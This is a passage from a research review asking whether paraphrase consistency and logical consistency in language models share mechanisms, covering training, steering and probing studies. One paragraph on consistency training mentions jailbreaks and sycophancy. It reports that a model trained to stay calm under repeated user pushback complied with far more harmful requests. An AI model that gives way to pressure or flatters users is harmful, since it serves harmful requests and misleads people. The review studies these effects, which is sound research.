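They collected 455,000 pairs of English words and definitions, and continued RoBERTa's training on predicting hidden words in these entries. They then averaged the resulting weights with the original ones, to keep what RoBERTa already knew:

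W = (W_original + W_dictionary) / 2 + AB.

A and B are small matrices, and only they change when the model learns a particular task. For RoBERTa-large, this meant training 2.6 million weights instead of 355 million.

The table compares this model with one that used the same low-rank training but only the original weights. It gives the percentage of inconsistent answers on BECEL, averaged over the datasets for each test.

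| Test | RoBERTa-base, original | With dictionary | RoBERTa-large, original | With dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 12.0 | 10.6 | 8.9 | 8.3 |
| Negation | 45.3 | 38.9 | 33.7 | 31.8 |
| Symmetry | 5.8 | 5.9 | 4.3 | 4.0 |
| Transitivity | 9.0 | 8.8 | 6.9 | 6.3 |

The smaller model improved significantly on four of the five paraphrase tests and all four negation tests, but on none of the tests of symmetry or transitivity. Its largest gain was on negation in MRPC, where inconsistency fell from 82.2 to 71.1 percent. The larger model's biggest change was on negation in BoolQ, where inconsistency fell from 43.3 to 37.8 percent.

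Jang and Lukasiewicz conclude that a better grasp of meaning mainly helps with paraphrases and negation, and that symmetry and transitivity need another solution. This fits the smaller model's results well. For the larger model, the average error fell by 6 to 9 percent on each of the four kinds of test, so the contrast is much less clear.

These results show that one training method can improve both kinds of consistency, but not that either improvement caused the other. Dictionary entries contain near-paraphrases ("unhappy" and "sad") as well as explicit negations ("not happy"), so the model could have learned about each separately. Averaging the weights may also have helped. With only the dictionary-trained weights, RoBERTa-large improved significantly on five of the 15 tests instead of seven, and became slightly less consistent on paraphrases in WiC. The experiments also had no control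 model with the same amount of extra training on ordinary text.

In another version, Jang and Lukasiewicz averaged in a third set of weights, from a model trained to match words with their meanings. That model was already better than usual at negation and antonyms. Adding its weights reduced negation inconsistency on three of the four datasets, for example from 77.0 to 69.3 percent on MRPC, and did not reduce paraphrase consistency on any of them. Improving how a model handles negation therefore doesn't have to make it less consistent across paraphrases. The paraphrase-trained baselines, Sem-Aug and Sem-CR, still had the best paraphrase scores on most datasets.

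### Training on implication and negation

Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2025), in *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, trained models directly on logical rules. Their loss is

L = −ln P(the rule holds),

where P comes from the model's own probabilities for the statements in the rule, treated as independent. If A entails B, the only forbidden case is that A is true and B is false, so

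P = 1 − p(A)(1 − p(B)).

For a statement and its negation, exactly one must be true, so

P = p(A)(1 − p(¬A)) + (1 − p(A))p(¬A).

The earlier model gave 0.9 to "Rome is the capital of Italy", 0.8 to its negation and 0.6 to "Rome is in Italy". The entailment holds with probability 1 − 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.64, for a loss of 0.45. The negation rule holds with probability 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26, for a loss of 1.35.

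The loss also favors confident answers over the noncommittal ones that pass many consistency tests. A model that assigns probability 0.5 to both a statement and its negation is coherent, but its loss is 0.69 because two independent guesses would contradict each other half the time.

Calanzone and colleagues trained three versions of a Llama 2 model with seven billion parameters, one on negation, one on implication, and one on both. The implication rule also required the model to judge the first statement correctly. The training facts covered seven things, including an albatross, a daffodil and a computer, and the test facts covered 85 other animals and plants.

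They tested each version with four prompts that each asked whether a statement was true but required different answer words. The table gives two scores for each prompt. Negation consistency is the share of statements for which the model changed its answer when the statement was negated. The factual score (F1) is high only if the model accepts most true statements and few false ones. Both scores have a maximum of 1.

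| Training | Score | true / false | yes / no | correct / incorrect | right / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Negation | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| | Facts | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Negation | Negation | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| | Facts | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Implication | Negation | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| | Facts | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Both | Negation | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
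| | Facts | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.80 |

Training on negation alone did not carry over to new prompt formats. The model was almost perfectly consistent with "true / false" and "yes / no", apparently the two formats used in training, but failed completely with the other two, possibly because it stopped giving valid answers. Even the near-perfect scores are weak evidence of understanding, because a model can get them by accepting every plain statement and rejecting every negated one.

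Training on implication had the opposite result. The model's factual scores were so high under all four prompts that it must have given the same answer to nearly every true fact. But it almost never changed its answer when a statement was negated, so it had apparently learned to ignore "not", and its negation consistency was far below the original model's. Training on a logical rule can therefore make a model more consistent across prompts while making it less logically consistent.

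Implication itself probably did not make the model steadier. When the first statement in a rule is true, the loss trains the model to accept both statements, so much of this training taught it correct answers. Ordinary training on statements labeled true or false did not have the same effect, and factual scores were between 0.11 and 0.40. But about 90 percent of those statements were false, and Calanzone and colleagues found in a related experiment that such training taught a model to call almost everything false.

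The version trained on both rules gives the best evidence that training on logic can help a model handle rewording. Its negation consistency stayed between 0.76 and 0.91 under all four prompts, although it was trained on the same formats as the version trained on negation alone. Results were similar for the newer Llama 3.1, with eight billion parameters, where training on both rules raised negation consistency from 0.26–0.50 to 0.71–0.90.

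This is still a narrow test of paraphrase consistency, because the prompts changed the instructions and answer words but not the wording of the facts. A model can also get similar overall scores under different prompts while making mistakes on different facts. Calanzone and colleagues define consistency across equivalent prompts but chose not to measure it, because they thought the result would depend too much on how they sampled the answers.

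Training on one logical rule also did not reliably improve consistency on another. Averaged over the four prompts, training on negation lowered implication consistency from 0.45 to 0.14, and training on implication lowered negation consistency from 0.34 to 0.01. The paper describes most of the effects between rules as positive, but it includes other measures in that tally, such as agreement with known facts.

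Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring, Evaluating and Improving Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, found a similar limit in preference judgments. They trained a Llama 3 model to choose the better of two summaries, using comparisons they had made free of contradictions. Transitivity rose from 81 to 95 percent, and the share of choices that stayed the same when the summaries swapped places rose from 70 to 91 percent. But consistency under negation fell from 64 to 61 percent, and rose to 88 percent only when the training included negated comparisons. Liu and colleagues tested ten prompt wordings, but only on models without this training, so the experiment doesn't show whether the training made the model more consistent across paraphrases.

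Training on reasoning problems may also improve both kinds of consistency. The model o4-mini, which OpenAI optimized for reasoning, did best on both kinds in the tests by Gu and Chen. But o4-mini also reasons before answering and differs from the other models in many other ways, any of which might explain the result.

### Correcting forecasts for one rule

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* describes a method that corrects forecasts without training the model. Researchers can use it to see, on a single scale, which inconsistencies tend to disappear together.

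The system corrects for paraphrase by rewording a question, getting a forecast for each version and averaging the two on a log-odds scale. It corrects for negation by asking about the opposite event and subtracting that forecast from 1 before averaging. Suppose a model gives an event a probability of 0.5 and its opposite 0.7. The second forecast implies 0.3 for the event, and averaging this with 0.5 on the log-odds scale gives about 0.4.

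One correction doesn't guarantee consistency. If three successive rewordings get forecasts of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, the system averages each of the first two with the next, giving about 0.55 and 0.65. These still differ, so the researchers repeated the process on the corrected forecasts, up to four times.

They also tried a correction based on related evidence, using the rule that an event's probability must equal the average of its probabilities given that a related event does or doesn't happen, weighted by how likely each case is. They applied it up to four times too, with a new related event each time.

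The table shows GPT-4o mini's average violations on questions from news articles after four rounds of each correction. Each violation is again measured by the trader's guaranteed profit, and a model fails a test if that profit is at least 0.01.

| Test | No correction | Paraphrase | Negation | Both | Related evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 0.013 | 0.002 | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0.005 |
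| Negation | 0.036 | 0.024 | 0.004 | 0.003 | 0.025 |
| Entailment | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Conjunction | 0.006 | 0.004 | 0.035 | 0.012 | 0.001 |
| Conditional probability | 0.062 | 0.071 | 0.131 | 0.077 | 0.040 |
| Average of all ten tests | 0.030 | 0.026 | 0.046 | 0.031 | 0.017 |

Each correction greatly reduced violations of its own rule. Correcting for negation also reduced paraphrase violations by about 60 percent, while correcting for paraphrase reduced negation violations by only a third. One would expect this difference if negation were the more general rule. But the negation of a negation is a paraphrase, so repeated negation corrections also average over different wordings of the original question, which could produce the same difference.

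The other untargeted tests did not reliably improve. Correcting for negation made violations of the conjunction rule almost six times as large and doubled those of the conditional-probability rule. Entailment improved, so the results partly match Dragonevskiy's prediction that gains on rules about two claims won't extend to rules about three.

Average violations can also hide failures. GPT-4o mini failed 44 percent of the negation tests after four rounds of paraphrase correction, compared with 43 percent before. One round of negation correction raised the failure rate on paraphrase tests from 27 to 36 percent, but four rounds lowered it to 17 percent.

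The related-evidence correction reduced the average violation on all ten tests, including paraphrase and negation, although the share of failed negation tests rose from 43 to 53 percent. Combining several forecasts likely removed some random variation, which would reduce many kinds of violation at once. Always forecasting 50 percent would also satisfy the paraphrase and negation rules, but it doesn't explain the result, because the corrected forecasts were slightly more accurate than the originals. The researchers suggest, but did not try, training a model on its own corrected forecasts, which would show whether such gains last without the correction.

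## Do the two kinds of consistency rely on separate mechanisms?

Nobody yet knows whether paraphrase consistency and logical consistency rely on separate mechanisms, because no study appears to have changed a model's internals and then tested both. Indirect evidence suggests the mechanisms are partly separate. Capable models seem to represent the truth of a statement in much the same way with and without "not", but processing the "not" takes extra steps, which other parts of the network can override.

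### What would count as separate mechanisms

The clearest evidence of separate mechanisms would come from two interventions on the same network. One would change how well the model's answers agree across paraphrases without affecting its consistency under negation or entailment. The other would do the reverse. Neuropsychologists call this pattern a double dissociation and use it to distinguish abilities in people with brain damage.

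One intervention isn't enough to show that the two kinds of consistency rely on separate mechanisms. Suppose that switching off part of a model lowers its negation consistency from 80 to 60 percent and leaves its paraphrase consistency at 95 percent. That part might be specific to negation, or negation might be harder for the model, in which case damage almost anywhere in the network would affect it first. If a second intervention lowered only paraphrase consistency, difficulty would be a much less likely explanation.

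Such an intervention is possible in principle, since the model in Dragonevskiy's example of the two authors was inconsistent across styles but consistent under negation within each style. Researchers would therefore have to compare each claim with a negation in the same wording, and also check accuracy to rule out a model that always gives the same answer.

Different scores on the two kinds of test are weaker evidence of separate mechanisms. The small models that Imel and Qi studied made much larger errors on exact opposites than on paraphrases, but a single mechanism could also produce that gap if opposites are harder to handle.

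If training affects the two kinds of consistency differently, that is also weak evidence of separate mechanisms, even when the scores move in opposite directions, as they did on BoolQ for Sem-CR. A change to a single mechanism could produce the same pattern. Suppose a model changes its answer only when an edit to the question shifts its internal state by more than some threshold. If 80 percent of paraphrases and 50 percent of negations fall below the threshold, the model is 80 percent consistent on paraphrases and 50 percent consistent on negations. If training then raises the threshold so that 90 percent of paraphrases and 65 percent of negations fall below it, paraphrase consistency rises to 90 percent and negation consistency falls to 35 percent.

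### Paraphrases inside the model

The models in this section are all transformers, which process text in layers. For each token, a transformer keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream, and every layer adds to these numbers. In each layer, attention heads move information from one token to another, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms the information at each token.

Elazar and colleagues examined these internal states in BERT and similar models. They filled each ParaRel pattern with many subjects and recorded the final-layer state at the blank. If this state mainly represented the fact, "The capital of Wales is ___" and "Wales's capital, ___" should produce similar states. In BERT-large, the states mostly grouped by pattern instead, so the states for two countries in the same wording tended to be more alike than those for one country in two wordings.

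They confirmed this with an automatic grouping method, run once with as many groups as patterns and once with as many groups as subjects. The groups matched the patterns better than the subjects. How well the groups matched had almost no correlation with how consistent the model was, except in one variant of BERT-large, where the correlation was about 0.4.

BERT could still have a representation of each fact that is shared across paraphrases. Its answers about capitals were highly consistent even though the hidden states that produced them grouped by wording. Elazar and colleagues conclude that only part of the state determines the answer, and that most of the distance between two states reflects features of the sentence that don't affect the answer. They looked only at the last layer, so an earlier layer might group sentences differently.

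Differences in wording may cause most of their trouble in the network's early layers. When Sadrieh trained newer models on many wordings at once, the gradients from different wordings conflicted mostly in those layers. But another line of work found that the early layers are poor predictors of whether two answers will differ.

### Editing and steering for paraphrase consistency

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Semantic Consistency of Large Language Models through Model Editing*, tried to find the components behind paraphrase inconsistency in Llama-2-7B-Chat. They collected 500 pairs of reworded prompts, half of which had received matching answers. For every attention head and MLP, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that used that component's output to predict whether the two answers would match. Probes on the early layers did about as well as guessing, and the most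 accurate ones were between layer 11 and the last layer, 32.

The researchers selected the components with the most accurate probes and added a fixed correction to the output of each. To calculate each correction, they subtracted the component's average output on all prompts from its average on consistently answered prompts, then multiplied the difference by five.

A second study, *LF-Steering* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025), made finer adjustments to a single layer. It used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that converts the layer's 4,096 numbers into 65,536 features, of which only 192 are active at a time. Each feature is meant to have a clearer meaning than a single number in the original layer. The study compared wordings that the model answered correctly with wordings it got wrong, and strengthened the features that differed most between them.

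The table gives average accuracy in percent, followed by the standard deviation across wordings of the task instructions. A smaller deviation means steadier performance.

| Change to the model | BoolQ | MRPC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4 ± 10.6 | 67.2 ± 5.4 |
| Correcting the selected components | 57.5 ± 5.1 | 68.6 ± 4.5 |
| Correcting random components | not tested | 61.5 ± 10.9 |
| Strengthening the selected features | 66.4 ± 3.4 | 68.4 ± 4.4 |
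| Strengthening random features | 51.1 ± 16.6 | not tested |
| Strengthening features in a random layer | 58.4 ± 8.0 | not tested |
| Retraining on reworded instructions | 81.8 ± 3.9 | 80.1 ± 2.4 |

Both methods made the model steadier and more accurate. Changing random components or features made it less steady, so the choice of components and features mattered. The choice of layer mattered less, since steering a random layer also improved on the original model. Retraining on reworded instructions raised accuracy far more than either method.

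It is less clear that these components handle the meaning of paraphrases. A probe can predict whether two answers will match by detecting that a question is hard, even if the component it reads has no influence on the match. The first study also applied the same correction to every prompt, so the correction could not bring two particular wordings of one fact closer together.

One of the features that the second study strengthened responds to phrases such as "Say 'yes' or 'no'". The original model answered fewer than half of these yes-or-no questions correctly, so the steering may have worked partly by helping it answer in the required form.

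Both studies supply one part of a double dissociation, an intervention that improves paraphrase consistency, but neither tested its effect on negation, entailment or any other logical relation. Their checks for side effects covered news topics, film reviews and summaries. BECEL already has negated items for BoolQ and MRPC, two of the datasets the studies used.

### Where training installs invariance

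*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) compared four places in the network where training can enforce agreement. Each prompt had a clean version and a "wrapped" version with misleading text added, such as a user's suggestion of a wrong answer. Like training on paraphrases, this training aims to stop an irrelevant difference from changing the response, although the paired prompts are not paraphrases of each other.

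| Target | What should match between the two prompts | How the training measures disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | the model's response | cross-entropy with the response to the clean prompt |
| Residual stream | the state of each shared token at every layer | mean squared difference |
| MLP states | the activity inside each MLP | one minus the cosine similarity |
| Attention | how each head divides its attention among tokens | Jensen–Shannon divergence |

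The three internal targets were closely related, since training on any one of them also reduced disagreement on the other two. Training on outputs reduced internal disagreement less, so a model can learn to respond similarly to two prompts without processing them much more similarly.

This finding weakens the case for the shared-representation hypothesis, because the ParaRel loss also compares only outputs. In these experiments, training on outputs satisfied the penalty without producing a shared representation. The result might differ for factual paraphrases, where a shared representation may be the easiest solution.

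Gautam and colleagues then measured how each kind of training shifted the internal states of a four-billion-parameter Gemma model, using 300 multiple-choice questions in which the user suggests an answer. The three internal methods shifted the states in similar directions. Output training shifted them in an unrelated direction, or a partly opposite one in deeper layers.

All four effects nevertheless passed through the middle layers. Blocking the shift in the residual stream at any one of these layers removed almost all of each effect, including that of output training. This is partly expected, because the residual stream carries nearly everything that one layer passes to the next. But it means output training changed more than the model's final choice of words.

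The researchers also copied a single middle-layer state from an internally trained model into the original one, using questions that the trained model answered correctly but on which the original had accepted the user's wrong suggestion. This recovered 78 percent of the improvement in accuracy, so at least for this kind of invariance, much of what the model learned was present at one point in the network.

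The training carried over better to problems that called for the same behavior. Output training against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety rules, also cut a measure of sycophancy by 58 percent. But training a model to stay calm when a user repeatedly rejected it raised the success rate of harmful requests from 49 to 87 percent. The model had apparently learned to keep cooperating under pressure, even with requests it should have refused.

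A model should also keep its answer when a question is paraphrased but reverse it when the question is negated, so paraphrase training could make it worse at handling negation even if both depend on the same pathway. Gautam and colleagues ran no tests of logical consistency, and they caution that their analysis does not establish a complete causal mechanism.

The three internal methods would also be hard to apply to ordinary paraphrases, because they compare the tokens that two prompts share. A wrapped prompt contains the clean one almost word for word, but a good paraphrase may share very few words with the original.

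### Does a truth direction survive negation?

Probes can also test whether a model represents truth the same way in statements and their negations. Researchers give the model many true and false statements, record its internal state at the end of each, and look for a direction that separates the two groups. The simplest choice is the average state for true statements minus the average for false ones. If the direction represents truth, then finding it with affirmative statements like "The city of Paris is in France" should also let researchers separate true from false among negated statements like "The city of Paris is not in Australia".

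Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, found that two early probing methods failed to generalize in very basic ways, and that one of them failed on statements containing "not". They also argue that, for conceptual reasons, such methods are unlikely to work even if language models have beliefs.

Marks and Tegmark (2023) suggest in *The Geometry of Truth* that a probe failing on negated statements may be detecting association rather than truth. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" both contain the closely associated words "Paris" and "France", but only the first is true. A probe that detects association would therefore be right about plain statements and wrong about negated ones. The association would also remain under most rewordings, so a model that answered from it could be very consistent across paraphrases and still contradict itself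 on every negation.

*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) gives a neat way to separate truth from association. Each fact appears in four forms: affirmative and true, affirmative and false, negated and true, and negated and false. Subtracting the average state for false statements from that for true ones gives a direction t_A for affirmative statements and t_N for negated ones. From these come two more:

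t_G ∝ t_A + t_N and t_P ∝ t_A − t_N.

The general direction t_G points toward truth whether or not the statement contains "not". The polarity direction t_P points toward truth for affirmative statements and toward falsehood for negated ones, as a direction that tracked association would.

Suppose the first number in each pair below measures the general direction and the second measures the polarity direction. A probe trained on affirmative statements uses t_A, so its average gap between true and false negated statements is t_A · t_N, which is calculated by multiplying the matching numbers in t_A and t_N and adding the results.

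| Strongest component | t_A | t_N | t_A · t_N | Result on negated statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polarity | (0.2, 1) | (0.2, −1) | −0.96 | ranks false above true |
| Both equal | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | 0 | no better than guessing |
| General truth | (1, 0.2) | (1, −0.2) | 0.96 | ranks true above false |

Real models seem to go through these three stages from early layers to later ones. In a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, Marks and Tegmark found that statements about cities and their negations first separated in opposite directions, then at right angles, and finally in the same direction.

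*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) traced the change across the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. From layer 4 onward, a probe could separate true from false affirmative statements almost perfectly. On negated statements, the same kind of probe was almost always wrong from layer 4 to layer 10, then worked well in the middle layers. At layer 7, the polarity direction accounted for 38 percent of the variation related to truth and the general direction for 10 percent. At layer 12, each accounted for about a third, and after that the general direction accounted for the larger share.

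These results help explain some earlier disagreements. *Truth is Universal* (Bürger et al., 2024) concluded that models represent truth in two dimensions, one of which depends on polarity. Its classifier separated simple true and false statements with 94 percent accuracy. But the paper looked at layer 12, where the two directions are about equally strong, so Poulis and colleagues regard the two-dimensional pattern as a temporary stage in the model's processing.

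The choice of layer may also have affected the results of *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes beat chance on none of the topics in Llama-2-7B, four in Llama-3.1-8B, five in Llama-3.1-70B and all six in its instruction-tuned version. A probe can beat chance, however, and still misclassify many statements. Bao and colleagues conclude that the inconsistency comes from the weaker models, not the probes. That is plausible, but they too probed Llama-3.1-8B at layer 12 and might have had more success a few layers later.

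The probes also worked for statements joined by "and" or "or", though usually less well for "or". But when a statement required the model to count how many of five cities were in Germany, a truth direction appeared only in late layers. Poulis and colleagues found that probes trained on simple facts generalized poorly to problems with several steps. Models therefore seem to recall facts and work things out from them at different stages.

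A probe can show that a model's internal state contains some information, but not that the model uses it. Marks and Tegmark tested whether models use truth information by adding a truth direction to a model's internal states while it classified false statements about Spanish words. They scored the effect as 0 if nothing changed and 1 if the model labeled the false statements true as confidently as it did true ones. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the effect was 0.77 for a direction found using plain statements about cities, and 0.85 when the data used to find the direction also included negated statements.

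The model therefore seems to use something close to this direction. But a direction separating likely from unlikely text, with no factual content, scored 0.70, so part of the effect may come from plausibility. The Spanish statements were also all affirmative, so the experiment does not show that moving a state along the truth direction would change the model's verdicts on a statement and its negation in opposite ways, as logical consistency requires.

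### How models process "not"

The most detailed account of negation is *How Language Models Process Negation*, by Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026). They gave six open models incomplete sentences such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a ___", along with versions without the "not". The models preferred the right answer to a fixed wrong one for 92 to 97 percent of the plain sentences, but only 45 to 58 percent of the negated ones.

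The "not" nevertheless affected the models' scores. Suppose a model scores "frog" 5 points above "mammal" after the plain sentence and 1 point above it after the negated one. It still gives the wrong answer after the negated sentence, but its preference has moved in the right direction. Zhou and colleagues found such a shift in every model for at least 95 percent of the sentences.

The researchers traced how this happens in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. In the Llama model, the early layers move information about "not" to the word it negates. Around layer 14, attention heads pass a representation of the whole phrase to the end of the sentence, where the model predicts the next word. For "not gas", for example, this representation makes "solid" a more likely next word. The researchers found signs that the model was constructing an opposite in this way in more than 80 percent of their examples,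 and signs that it was also suppressing the negated concept in over 30 percent.

Later attention heads, around layer 17, work against this result by favoring words associated with the negated concept, such as "frog" after "not an amphibian". Zhou and colleagues restricted the last token to attending only to itself and the first token from a chosen layer onward. With the best starting layer for each model, accuracy on the negated sentences rose by 8 to 21 points, to between 64 and 69 percent. These gains are probably somewhat too high, because they chose each starting layer by its results on the same sentences.

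Accuracy on the plain sentences had almost reached its normal level by that layer, so disabling the later attention hardly affected it. This is the closest anyone has come to half of a double dissociation, because the intervention greatly improved one ability and left another nearly unchanged. But the second ability was accuracy on plain sentences, not paraphrase consistency. The researchers wrote every question in four formats but do not report whether the answers agreed across them.

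The same shortcut could explain how paraphrase training might make models worse at handling negation. Heads that respond to associated words and ignore "not" would give similar answers to many rewordings of a question, so penalizing disagreement between answers could strengthen those heads. Nobody appears to have looked for this effect. Zhou and colleagues followed the development of only one model, OLMo 2. Its accuracy on negated sentences fell sharply early in training and then partly recovered, which suggests that the shortcut forms early.

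*Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* (2026) studied a much older and smaller model and found less clear results. It identified a small set of attention heads that seemed to carry the effect of negation. Disabling them made GPT-2 less sensitive to "not" on the study's main sentences but more sensitive on a second dataset. The heads can apparently help with negation in one set of sentences and interfere with it in another, so they are unlikely to form a general negation module.

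Some of the components that predict paraphrase inconsistency and some of those that process negation are in the middle layers of 32-layer Llama models. This overlap is not evidence of a shared mechanism, because the studies used different versions of Llama and each layer contains dozens of heads that can do unrelated things.

### Three accounts of the relation

The simplest account is a strong form of the shared-representation hypothesis, which holds that a model has one representation of each fact and that its answers to every paraphrase, negation and consequence follow automatically from that representation.

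A second account also assumes a shared representation, but adds separate operations that act on it. The model recalls that Pauw was born in Amsterdam, and other components then apply the "not" or infer that he was born in the Netherlands. Paraphrase training could make recall more reliable without improving those operations.

On the third account, the model has no shared representation and has learned to answer each form of question separately. Paraphrase training would make its answers agree across the forms it was trained on, but would improve logical consistency only by chance.

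| Finding | One shared representation | Shared representation, separate operations | Separate habits |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT's final states group by wording | explains poorly | compatible | explains well |
| One truth direction works with and without "not" in later layers | explains well | explains well | explains poorly |
| Disabling late attention improves negation but hardly affects plain sentences | explains poorly | explains well | compatible |
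| Small models make larger errors on exact opposites than on paraphrases | explains poorly | explains well | compatible |
| Models that learn a fact in one direction cannot reverse it | explains poorly | compatible | explains well |
| Models can write out a fact and then apply a rule to it, but struggle to do both at once | explains poorly | explains well | explains poorly |

The second account fits the evidence from newer models best. It is compatible with the reversal curse if the operation that looks up a fact works only from the subject, and with BERT's grouping by wording if the fact occupies only a small part of the state. The third account may be more accurate for older and smaller models, such as BERT, or for facts that a model has seen in very few forms. Different accounts could also fit different layers of the same network, since Llama's early layers seem to track association and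 its later layers something closer to truth.

On the second account, training on paraphrases could still improve logical consistency somewhat. If a model fails on a negated question because it cannot recall the fact from that wording, the training should help by improving recall. But if the model recalls the fact and a late shortcut then overrides the "not", training on paraphrases does not penalize the shortcut.
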